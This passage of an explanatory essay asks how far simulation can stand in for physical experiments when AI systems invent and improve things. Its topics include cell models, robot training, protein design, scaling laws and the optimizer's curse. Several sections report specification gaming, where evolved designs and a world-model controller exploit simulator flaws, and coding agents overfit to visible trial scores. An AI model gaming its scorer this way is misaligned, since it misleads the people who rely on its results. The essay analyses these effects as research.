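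Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* describes a model trained on more than 564 million cell states. In all 32 of Google's comparisons, it predicted better than a baseline that used the average response. Researchers used the model to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognize and attack. They ran more than a million simulated trials, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, and then tested some of the most promising drugs in the laboratory. Several worked, and the immune cells then destroyed tumour cells that they could not clear before.

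The model did not save a million experiments, since nobody would have run them. Google doesn't report what share of the chosen drugs failed or compare it with the success rate of drugs picked by experts, so the number of tests saved is unknown. Other researchers are divided about such models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports the result in its title for four data sets. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as open, because large models do better on some newer measures.

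Arc Institute ran a harder contest this autumn. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) asked for predictions in six types of cell for which it released only measurements of undisturbed cells. This is closer to what medicine needs, because some human cells don't survive outside the body long enough to experiment on. Final entries were due on 5 November.

### Simulating a whole bacterium

Another approach is to simulate a cell from its parts. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) does this for JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists had reduced to fewer than 500 genes. The simulation follows the cell's chemistry, genes, growth and division. Images of real cells helped set how the membrane grows in the simulation.

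The bacterium completes this cycle in 105 minutes. The University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that the simulation needs six days on two graphics processors, and would have taken nearly twice as long without a separate processor for copying the chromosome. The simulation is therefore about 80 times slower than the cell, though Kevin Kelly granted in 2008 that a simulated cell would one day run much faster than a living one. ScienceBlog reports that 50 simulated cycles took about 15,000 processor hours, and that the team wanted to see how all the processes in a cell fit together, which no single experiment can show, and did not intend to replace experiments.

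The main obstacle to simulating a human cell may be missing data on reaction rates rather than computing power. A typical human cell has roughly 60,000 times the volume of this bacterium and takes about 14 times as long to divide. If the work grew in proportion to both, simulating one cell cycle would take around 240 million processor hours. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply that in about half a day, if they could share the work. But a human cell has about 40 times as many genes, and nobody has measured how fast most of its molecules react with one another. An AI could compute some of those rates, though for reactions between large proteins, a small error in the computed energy again causes a large error in the rate.

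### Robots that practise in simulation

In robotics, the simulator often solves ordinary equations of motion, and the learned part is the robot's controller, a neural network. The controller is trained in simulation and then has to work on a real machine. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance between the two. If a robot hand grips a cup in 95% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones, the gap is 35 percentage points. Contact is a common cause of the gap because friction depends on details of the two surfaces that a simulator replaces with a single number.

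Domain randomization narrows the gap by giving up on finding the right number. For each practice session, the simulator picks the friction, the weight of the cup, the delay in the motors and the lighting at random from wide ranges. Training then looks for the controller π with the best average score,

average over ξ of score(π, ξ),

where ξ stands for all the random choices together. If a controller copes with thousands of different simulated worlds, the real one may be just another variation. The method needs no exact measurement of the real cup. However, the ranges must include the true values, and randomization does not help with an effect that the simulator leaves out altogether. A controller that has to cope with every kind of friction may also be slower or clumsier than one built for the real kind.

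OpenAI used the method in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Understanding AI cites it as a case where practice in simulation carried over to reality, with significant caveats. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the network learned only how to move the fingers. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when it needed 15 turns, a success rate of about 97% per turn, and in 20% of attempts after the hardest scrambles. All of its practice was in simulation and lasted the equivalent of about 13,000 years, which no real hand could have done. The success rates, however, came from trials on the real hand.

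Researchers would like to replace some of those trials as well. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action, sometimes as video. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team ran eight versions of a robot controller inside a video world model and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The model predicted well which versions would perform better. That is enough to choose between versions, just as a simulation that overstates the strength of every glue by 20% still identifies the strongest one. But a ranking doesn't show how often a robot will fail, so a company that needs to know whether it drops one cup in 100 or one in 1,000 also needs an accurate failure rate.

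Comparing simulated and real results for only a few controllers also leaves much uncertainty. If simulated and real success rates for eight controllers have a correlation of 0.9 (where 1 is perfect), the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Validating a world model also requires real trials, which offset some of the trials it saves. The model can still reduce the total number of real trials if later controllers resemble the eight closely enough for the validation to hold.

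### Waymo's simulated miles

Waymo has probably taken simulated practice further than any other company that makes robots for public use. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo would never have driven 20 billion real miles, so the simulated total doesn't measure how much real driving simulation saved. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee argues that the real miles made the simulated ones useful, because Waymo needed real driving to check and improve its simulator.

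Real miles still matter because fatal crashes are rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, a company would need about 250 million real miles without a death to be reasonably sure that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Even if the first 20 million had been free of deaths, the true death rate could have been 12 times the human rate. Simulated miles could replace the missing real ones only if the simulator produced dangerous situations as often as they occur on real streets, and if simulated drivers and pedestrians reacted to them like real ones.

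Waymo can still learn a lot by replaying a near miss in simulation thousands of times with small changes. In February 2026 it presented a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and laser-scanner data for events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado. The model can do this because it was trained on a vast range of videos and Waymo's own recordings. But it is hard to check whether the simulated tornado scan is accurate, because almost nobody has scanned a real one from a car.

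Lee noted that Waymo did not yet carry passengers on freeways. Waymo started doing so in November 2025, but even with practice in simulation, it first needed nearly two years of freeway trips with its own employees on board.

### Language models as simulators

AI agents that work on computers can practise in simulation too. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports on an experiment by researchers at Microsoft, Princeton and elsewhere. They asked language models to predict the result of each action in five text-based environments, including household chores, a science laboratory and an online shop. Given three examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of the household correctly 77% of the time. Two much smaller models exceeded 99% after training on records of agents acting in that environment. In an environment of story puzzles,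 they reached only about 70%.

The chance of ten correct predictions in a row is about 90% when each prediction is 99% accurate, but below 3% when accuracy is 70%. Some mistakes are harmless, so the researchers also checked whether plans made inside the simulator worked in the original environment. In the household and the laboratory, these plans succeeded at least 90% as often as plans made in the original environment.

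In the shop the figure was only about 70%, and it varied widely between agents. A language model can't deduce what a shop has in stock. When the researchers started each simulation with real observations from the shop, the figure rose to nearly 100%. The simulated shop also kept improving with more records, up to the 70,000 they tried, while the simulated household and laboratory stopped improving at about 20,000.

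The method saved almost no real tests, because the "real" household and laboratory were computer programs that an agent could have used directly. It would be more valuable for a live website, where practice is slow and a mistaken order costs money, but each of the tens of thousands of training records would then have to come from an agent using the actual site.

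## Searching for designs in an imperfect simulator

A simulator with a small average error can still mislead an AI that uses it to search for the best design. Under the fifth premise, the simulator must be accurate for the designs the system picks, but a system that picks the highest of thousands of scores will tend to pick designs whose scores are too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an AI uses a simulator to score 1,000 turbine blades. Each blade has a true quality *V*, the simulator makes an error *X*, and the score is

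U = V + X.

Let *V* and *X* be independent, and let both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score:

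average V for a given U = U/2.

The winning blade is therefore truly worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even if the simulator's errors average zero across all the blades, because the blade with the highest score tends to be one whose error raised its score. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, gives figures for equally good options. The winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with 30.

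The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They later corrected a mistake in their simulation that had made the effect look too small (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When the options' true values were one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22.

The choice can still be a good one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. A blade worth 2.3 is much better than one picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average. A perfect simulator would have found a blade worth 3.2. The workshop can recover most of the difference by casting and testing the ten highest-scoring blades, the best of which will be worth about 3.0.

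The curse does harm when an engineer trusts the winner's score enough to skip the test. Suppose blade shapes run at 1,020 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and the simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 20. The coolest of 1,000 shapes will have a simulated temperature of about 928 degrees, which is 72 below the alloy's limit of 1,000. For a blade picked in advance, the simulated temperature would be at least 72 degrees too low only about once in 6,000 times. But the winning shape's true temperature is 974 degrees on average, and the chance that it exceeds the limit is about 1 in 30.

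### When more search stops helping

If the AI searches a million blades, the best score rises to 6.9 and the winner's true quality to 3.4. More search still finds a better blade, but only because very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the typical error is about as large as before, but one in 400 exceeds 10 and one in 40,000 exceeds 100. The results are then very different:

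| Errors | Blades searched | Winner's typical score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Bell curve | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | about 13 | about 0.25 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | about 420 | below 0.01 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a huge score nearly always comes from one huge error, and the blade behind it is about average.

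Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually does no better than picking at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality keeps rising. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* works through a heavy-tailed example in which mild selection improves quality but stronger selection undoes the gain.

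Both proofs assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems false in practice. The same feature can cause an error in the simulator and ruin the real blade. For example, a wall thinner than one cell of the simulator's grid might get an excellent score but burn through within minutes. In such cases, searching more can produce worse designs than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if large errors are common enough, the score can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, gives a case in which pushing the score up drives the goal down to its lowest possible value.

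Engineers can learn little about a simulator's rare errors from its average error on ordinary blades. If they check 100 blades, they will almost certainly miss an error that affects one blade in 40,000, but an AI that searches a million blades will come across it about 25 times.

### Designs that exploited the simulator

Programming mistakes can produce very large errors of this kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies the best designs with random changes. In several of the stories, designs scored well because of a flaw in the simulated physics.

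Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements but not for very fast ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors added up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect solutions almost immediately. The controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

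In a third case, William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the kind of energy model common in chemistry. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists had checked their model carefully beforehand. They corrected it, but the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then gave up the collaboration.

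Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so nobody can estimate from them how often such failures happen. The stories also describe mistakes that were easy to notice, such as carbon atoms all sitting at one point. A blade that seems 30 degrees cooler because of a slightly wrong formula would look normal. The searches were good at finding bugs, though. Once Sims had fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

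Newer systems still have this problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 more stories, many from recent machine learning, and argues that large models trained on internet data can make such failures worse.

Learned simulators have flaws of their own. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a network on 10,000 recordings of random play in a video game where the player must dodge fireballs. A small controller then practised inside the network's simulation of the game. In early runs, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. These movements don't work in the real game.

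The simulated game had an adjustable amount of randomness. At the lowest setting, the monsters never fired. The controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulation, out of a maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, where random moves lasted slightly longer, at 210. With much more randomness, the simulated score fell to 918 and the real one rose to 1,092, above the 750 needed to count as solving the game. With a little more still, the real score fell back to 753. Ha and Schmidhuber could not have picked the best setting from the simulated scores, which were highest where the real score was lowest. They identified it by playing the real game 100 times at each setting.

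Today's coding agents, which write and run their own programs, can also tune a design too closely to the score they see. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave 51 robot-engineering tasks to 11 combinations of an AI model and its software tools, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one group of tasks, the agents had four hours to train a robot controller and could request trial scores as they worked. The feedback helped, and in 29 of 36 sessions they submitted a better controller than the first one they tried. When the agents could practise on the final test's tasks, the trial score predicted the final score to within 5 points.

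When the final test added disturbances the agents had never seen, the final score was 19 points below the trial score in one simulated environment and 41 points below in another. Several agents made up disturbances to practise on, but none closed the gap. Part of the drop occurred because the final test was harder, which would have lowered any controller's score.

Another task was to design a wheeled base that could carry several kinds of robot arm. The instructions listed every property the base needed, including stability, but not how the test would measure them. Most of the nine designs passed the structural checks, but all nine got zero credit for static stability with the arm that suited them worst. Ma and colleagues ran everything in simulation, so a sim-to-real gap did not cause these failures.

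### Defences

One defence is to mark down uncertain scores. The remedy in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* combines each score with what the designers knew beforehand. If blades of this kind have an average quality *m*, then for bell-curve errors

corrected score = m + (U − m) × s²/(s² + e²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of true quality and *e* is the standard deviation of the simulator's error. In the first example *s* and *e* are equal and *m* is 0, so the correction lowers the winning score from 4.6 to 2.3, its true average value.

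The correction changes the ranking only if some scores are more uncertain than others. A commenter on the post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by a random amount, up to 19 in either direction, and the highest label is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins, but would take the box with 50 after marking down the uncertain labels.

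A designer needs the corrected value for some decisions and only the ranking for others. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats picking the best option and estimating how good that pick is as separate problems. An AI must solve both to skip the engine test.

The correction also requires a good estimate of *e*, which is hardest to get for unusual designs. Disagreement among several networks, the measure that Kellner and colleagues used for liquids, gives too low an estimate if the networks share a mistake.

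Designers can also require success in several simulators. Suppose a bug in one simulator inflates the scores of 1 design in 1,000. A search through a million designs will find about 1,000 with inflated scores. If three simulators each have such a bug, and the bugs affect designs independently, only one design in a billion will have inflated scores in all three. Domain randomization applies the same idea to thousands of versions of one simulator, but those versions share most of their code. Even separately written simulators can omit the same thing, such as desert sand.

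The curse matters less for the weak claim than for the strong one because a physical test of the winner immediately exposes a wildly inflated score. The curse is more dangerous if the AI keeps learning from faulty scores without such a test. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that when a robot misjudges whether it succeeded, training can reinforce the mistake, and the robot then repeats it on real hardware.

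### Choosing what is easy to predict

Inventors can also choose designs that are easy to predict, which is a better defense of the fast scenarios than any of these corrections. Suppose an AI searches only 100 simple blades, for which the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The winner's score will be about 2.6 and its true quality about 2.5. That is better than the true quality of 2.3 from searching 1,000 blades with an error standard deviation of 1, as long as the simple blades are equally good on average.

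The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this idea into a method he calls exploratory engineering, which deals with machines that the laws of physics allow but nobody can build yet. Since there is no prototype to test, the designer uses parts that are easy to analyse, makes pessimistic assumptions where data are missing, and leaves wide margins. The resulting design is a lower bound on what should be possible, and engineers could eventually build something better.

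In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a liquid-fuel rocket could reach orbit, 54 years before one did. But nobody could have built a working rocket from his calculations alone, and many rockets exploded during development. Exploratory engineering therefore supports claims about what technology can eventually do much better than claims about how few tests that will take.

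How much a margin helps depends on how the errors are distributed. The machine that always applies 10% more than the average energy needed to break a bond will succeed every time if that energy never varies by more than 5%. But if the energy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the machine fails on about 1 bond in 44, which would ruin any product that requires thousands of such steps. Doubling the margin to 20% reduces the failures to about 1 in 30,000.

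But a wider margin can also break bonds that should stay intact. Suppose the machine must break a carbon–carbon bond, which takes 3.6 electronvolts, without breaking a nearby carbon–hydrogen bond, which takes about 4.3. With a 10% margin, the machine applies about 4.0 electronvolts, and the carbon–hydrogen bond should survive even if it is 5% weaker than average. With a 20% margin, it applies 4.3 and may break both.

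The optimizer's curse also applies to margins. An AI that searches a million designs for the widest computed margin will favour designs whose margins the simulator overstates. It would do better to pick designs for reasons that don't depend on the computed margin, such as familiar materials and few moving parts.

### Designed proteins

Proteins are the best test of Drexler's idea, because laboratories have made and measured many thousands of designs. In 1981 he argued that designing a protein should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds. A designer can look for a chain of amino acids (the units that make up a protein) that folds much more readily into one shape than any other, whereas natural proteins did not evolve to be predictable. He was right. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues made Top7, a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Its measured structure matched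 the design to within about the width of an atom, and it stayed folded nearly to the boiling point of water. Reliable predictions for most natural proteins came only in 2020, with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

Researchers still needed experiments to learn which designs were predictable. In 2017 Gabriel Rocklin and colleagues reported testing more than 15,000 small designed proteins. They used the results of each round to improve the next, and the share of designs that folded stably rose from 6% to 47%.

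A harder task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. In 2022 Longxing Cao and colleagues tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target, and usually fewer than 1% of them worked. A neural network called RFdiffusion raised the rate to 19% in 2023. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported that 10% to 100% of designs from a program called BindCraft worked, depending on the target, with an average of about 46%. The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported 16% for antibodies, which are especially hard to design. The number of laboratory tests per success fell from more than 100 to an average of about two to six, depending on the method. The comparison is rough because the targets and the definitions of success differ, but it strongly supports the weak claim.

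Protein designers have also encountered the optimizer's curse. Some researchers used AlphaFold in reverse, changing the amino acids until the network predicted with high confidence that the chain would fold into a definite shape. Most of the proteins they made this way were insoluble and therefore useless. Justas Dauparas and colleagues kept the shapes but used a different network, ProteinMPNN, to choose the amino acids, and 73 of the 96 proteins they tested were soluble. BindCraft similarly checks its designs with a version of AlphaFold that it did not use to create them.

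Chai's results show that failures can cluster by target. The company tested up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets and found a working one for half the targets. If every antibody had an independent 16% chance of working, a set of 20 would contain no working antibody only about 3% of the time. The model must therefore be good at some targets and poor at others, and ordering more designs for a difficult target may not help much.

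An AI that needs one binder for a fairly easy target can succeed without perfect predictions. If each design independently has a 46% chance of working, the chance that ten all fail is 0.2%. The courier's nanomachine is much harder. If it requires ten new attachments between proteins, and each has a 46% chance of working, the chance that all ten work on the first attempt is about 1 in 2,400. An AI could test the attachments separately first, but that would take experiments. A machine or a drug also has to do something useful once it is attached.

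AlphaFold, which several of these methods depend on, learned from the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

### Building with single molecules

Molecular manufacturing has no such record to learn from. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler described factories that would build products by moving reactive molecules into place one at a time, but nobody has built one. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and called for experiments.

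One basic step would be to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In 2004 David Mann and colleagues used DFT to study a tool that holds the pair with two germanium or silicon atoms. The pair bonded readily to the surface, but withdrawing the tool and leaving the pair behind took about 1 electronvolt more than pulling the pair off with it. In five simulated attempts, the germanium tool left the pair in place only once, and the silicon tool never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

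Critics who work with such simulations say that the methods fast enough to be practical have errors larger than the energy differences that matter, but this depends on the step. One electronvolt is about 23 kilocalories per mole, eight times the average error of Skala, Microsoft's learned functional, so the two studies probably disagreed because they modelled the pulling and the motion of the atoms differently. The critics have a stronger case where the outcome depends on weak attractions between surfaces, which the simplest versions of DFT describe badly, or on how the atoms at a surface rearrange themselves.

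Designers could avoid those cases by choosing reactions with large energy differences. At room temperature, the chance that heat alone makes a step go wrong is roughly

exp(−ΔE / RT),

where ΔE is the extra energy that the wrong outcome needs. To keep that chance below 1 in 10¹⁵, ΔE must be at least about 20 kilocalories per mole. If the calculation could be off by 3, the designer can insist on a computed value of 23. This is a good example of what a safety margin can do, and it shows that designers can tolerate errors well above chemical accuracy. But it works only if some reaction has such a large difference and the designer has thought of every way the step could go wrong. Mann and colleagues did find two further problems by calculation. Two of the tools would stick together if they touched, and a tool could pick up stray hydrogen from its neighbour.

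The first serious attempt to do this on real diamond failed for more mundane reasons. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had doubted Drexler's plans, began a project to test the idea in 2008. After ten months, his team had only a few blurry images of the surface. The microscope's tip had to be sharp to a single atom, but diamond kept damaging it, and each repair meant moving the tip to a metal sample and back. The team switched to silicon and flipped pairs of atoms by mechanical force.

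Moriarty's experience is a problem for using exploratory engineering to avoid experiments. Designers can choose a predictable machine, but they have to build the first one with existing tools, which may be much less predictable. Proteins largely avoid this problem because living cells will make almost any protein if given the right gene. Drexler therefore proposed in 1981 that engineers use proteins to build the first molecular machines.

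## Testing software and new AI models

Moriarty's team had a plan for placing atoms but no reliable tool to carry it out. Programmers rarely have this problem, because a sorting routine is built once it is written. An AI can run the routine on ten thousand lists, check that each comes out in order, and time it on the kind of processor that customers use. These tests take seconds and need no workshop. They are experiments on the product itself, not simulations, so the objection that simulations are inaccurate doesn't apply.

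A proof can replace some of those runs. If a proof checker confirms that the routine sorts every possible list correctly, the AI doesn't need to test it on the ten thousand lists, though it still has to run the routine to time it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that AI systems have improved themselves most where the checks are most reliable. They ranked proof checkers as the most reliable check and a model's opinion of its own work as the least.

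The NanoGPT speedrun shows how fast progress can be when tests are quick. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The research organization METR then let six AI models try to improve a version that was already very fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

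Confirming small gains therefore takes repeated tests, even in software. Suppose the training time varies by 1% from run to run, and an AI wants to confirm a gain of 0.5%. It needs about 32 runs of each version before the gain is twice the uncertainty in the comparison. At two minutes per run, the runs take about two hours in total.

An AI can sometimes replace even these runs with stored results. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms* describes a search for rules that tell a language model how many solutions to attempt and when to abandon one. The researchers recorded the model's attempts in advance, so the coding agent could test thousands of rules without running the model again. The search took 160 minutes and cost about $40. At one setting, the resulting rule matched the accuracy of a standard method that takes a majority vote among 64 answers, while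 generating about 70% less text. The recordings were enough because the rules only chose among attempts the model would have made anyway, but an AI that changed the model itself would have needed new ones.

### Small training runs in place of large ones

A new AI model is also software, but building one means training it, which can take months. Marin, an open project at the non-profit organization Open Athena, planned about 80 days of training on 768 chips for a model with 535 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers can't do a training run that large for every idea, so they try ideas on small models first. The small run stands in for the large one, much as a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel does for the real wing.

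Developers use scaling laws to get from small runs to large ones. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the loss falls along a power law as developers add computing, data and parameters. A common form is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b),

where *C* is the amount of computing, *E* is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to small runs.

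Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing and reach losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. With a floor of 2, the part above the floor is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64, so it shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase. A run 300 times larger than the last is 2.48 tenfold increases further on, and its predicted loss is

2 + 0.64 × 0.8^2.48 ≈ 2.37.

Marin has made forecasts like this for real models. Before training a 25-billion-parameter model with 10²³ operations, it published a forecast of the model's final loss, based on runs that used 1/300 as much computing. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. A later model with 129 billion parameters and a different design came within 1% of its forecast, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

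These small errors correspond to large differences in computing. In the example above, lowering the loss by 0.2% would take about 14% more computing, and lowering it by 1% would take about twice as much. A forecast with a 1% error is good enough to decide whether a large model is worth training, but too rough to show whether a trick that saves 10% of the computing has worked. Comparing two small runs, one with the trick and one without, can be more accurate because they share many errors, but the result applies to the large model only if the trick helps equally at every size.

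Marin again published a forecast for its 535-billion-parameter model, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. A better result than predicted would therefore not show that the scaling law was wrong.

Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. If a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about one problem in a million. At 90% per step it solves 12%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A developer who looks only at solved problems would see almost no change during most of that improvement. Marin found that its models' benchmark accuracy stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even when the probabilities they gave to correct answers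 were improving. It therefore forecasts those probabilities first, then uses data from other models to convert them to accuracy.

Other benchmark scores get worse as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that learns from the training records of public models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.04%.

Small runs can also miss faults. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes a calculation, split across several chips, that went wrong about once in 10,000 steps in one run out of ten. Even in an affected run, a 1,000-step test would have a 90% chance of missing the fault. The full training run took about 390,000 steps, so the fault could have appeared about 39 times. Dial's team found it by spending as much time as possible on the real hardware in the month before launch,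 looking for problems nobody had predicted.

### Improvements that shrink, grow or reverse

Some improvements fade as models get larger. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tested starting training with smaller random numbers, which lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Two other parts of the design were suppressing the benefit, and removing both obstacles restored it. This case gives some support to the view that a self-improving system could do without real experiments, because an AI that understands why an improvement fades may be able to recover it.

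Other improvements are much larger at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A developer who compared them only on the easy target would have seen about a quarter of the advantage found on the harder one. Even these models were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters.

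Gundlach and colleagues also found that several changes saved less computing together than their separate results predicted. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold saving. An AI that tests each idea alone in a small run may therefore overestimate the ideas' combined effect.

An improvement can even become a disadvantage. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared two optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters. The newer one, Muon, needed 10 to 15% less text than the standard one, AdamW, to reach the same loss. This comparison covered five model sizes, from 100 million to 4 billion parameters, so it was good evidence that the gain would last as models grew.

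But developers usually train a model further for particular tasks (fine-tuning). In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) made nearly 600 initial training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs to see which optimizer gives the better model after fine-tuning. They measured both how well a model learned the new task and how much it forgot. Muon gave better results when there was little initial training data, but AdamW did better with enough data, even though Muon still had the lower loss before fine-tuning. On one set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 per parameter for models with 600 million.

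A test on small models can therefore pick the wrong optimizer for a large one. But a developer could fine-tune small models of several sizes and notice the trend, as Li and colleagues did, and so avoid the mistake without training a large model.

### Users, markets and other machines

When software acts on the outside world, testing it in simulation again depends on how accurately that world can be simulated. An AI can check in seconds that a new checkout page for an online shop works, but not that customers will buy more. Suppose the new page might raise the share of visitors who buy something from 5% to 5.1%. To detect that difference reliably, the shop must show each version to about 750,000 people. With 100,000 visitors a day, that takes 15 days, however quickly the AI wrote the page. The shop would have to wait a year to find out whether customers are still coming back by then.

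The AI could try the page on simulated customers instead, but somebody would have to check them against real ones. Similarly, developers of a trading program can replay last year's prices, but those prices don't react to the program's orders the way a real market would.

The computers may also differ from those in the test. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Testing the new program alone would not have found the fault. A program that controls a robot or an engine must also work despite differences between simulation and reality (the sim-to-real gap).

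### Predicting a more capable successor

An AI that wants to replace itself with a better version would like to know in advance how that version will behave, but it cannot rely on a method that works for every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

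Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting the number 7. Rice's theorem is that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. This limit applies to an AI however intelligent it is, because the proof covers every method a computer could carry out.

But both theorems are about methods that must work for all programs, and an AI can choose which programs to write. A program that counts from 1 to 10, for example, will clearly stop. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. A better AI could produce such proofs far faster.

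Deciding what to prove is the harder problem. The specification of a sorting routine fits in one sentence, but nobody has written an exact specification of "better at chemistry" or "never gives harmful advice". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems instead of requiring a proof.

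Testing suits software because an AI can find out what a program will do in its next million steps by running it for a million steps. No general method can do this much faster for every program. But a new AI model has to be trained before it can be run, and months-long training runs are one of the two main obstacles discussed in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tests also cover only some situations, and a system that has passed many tests may still fail in rare cases.

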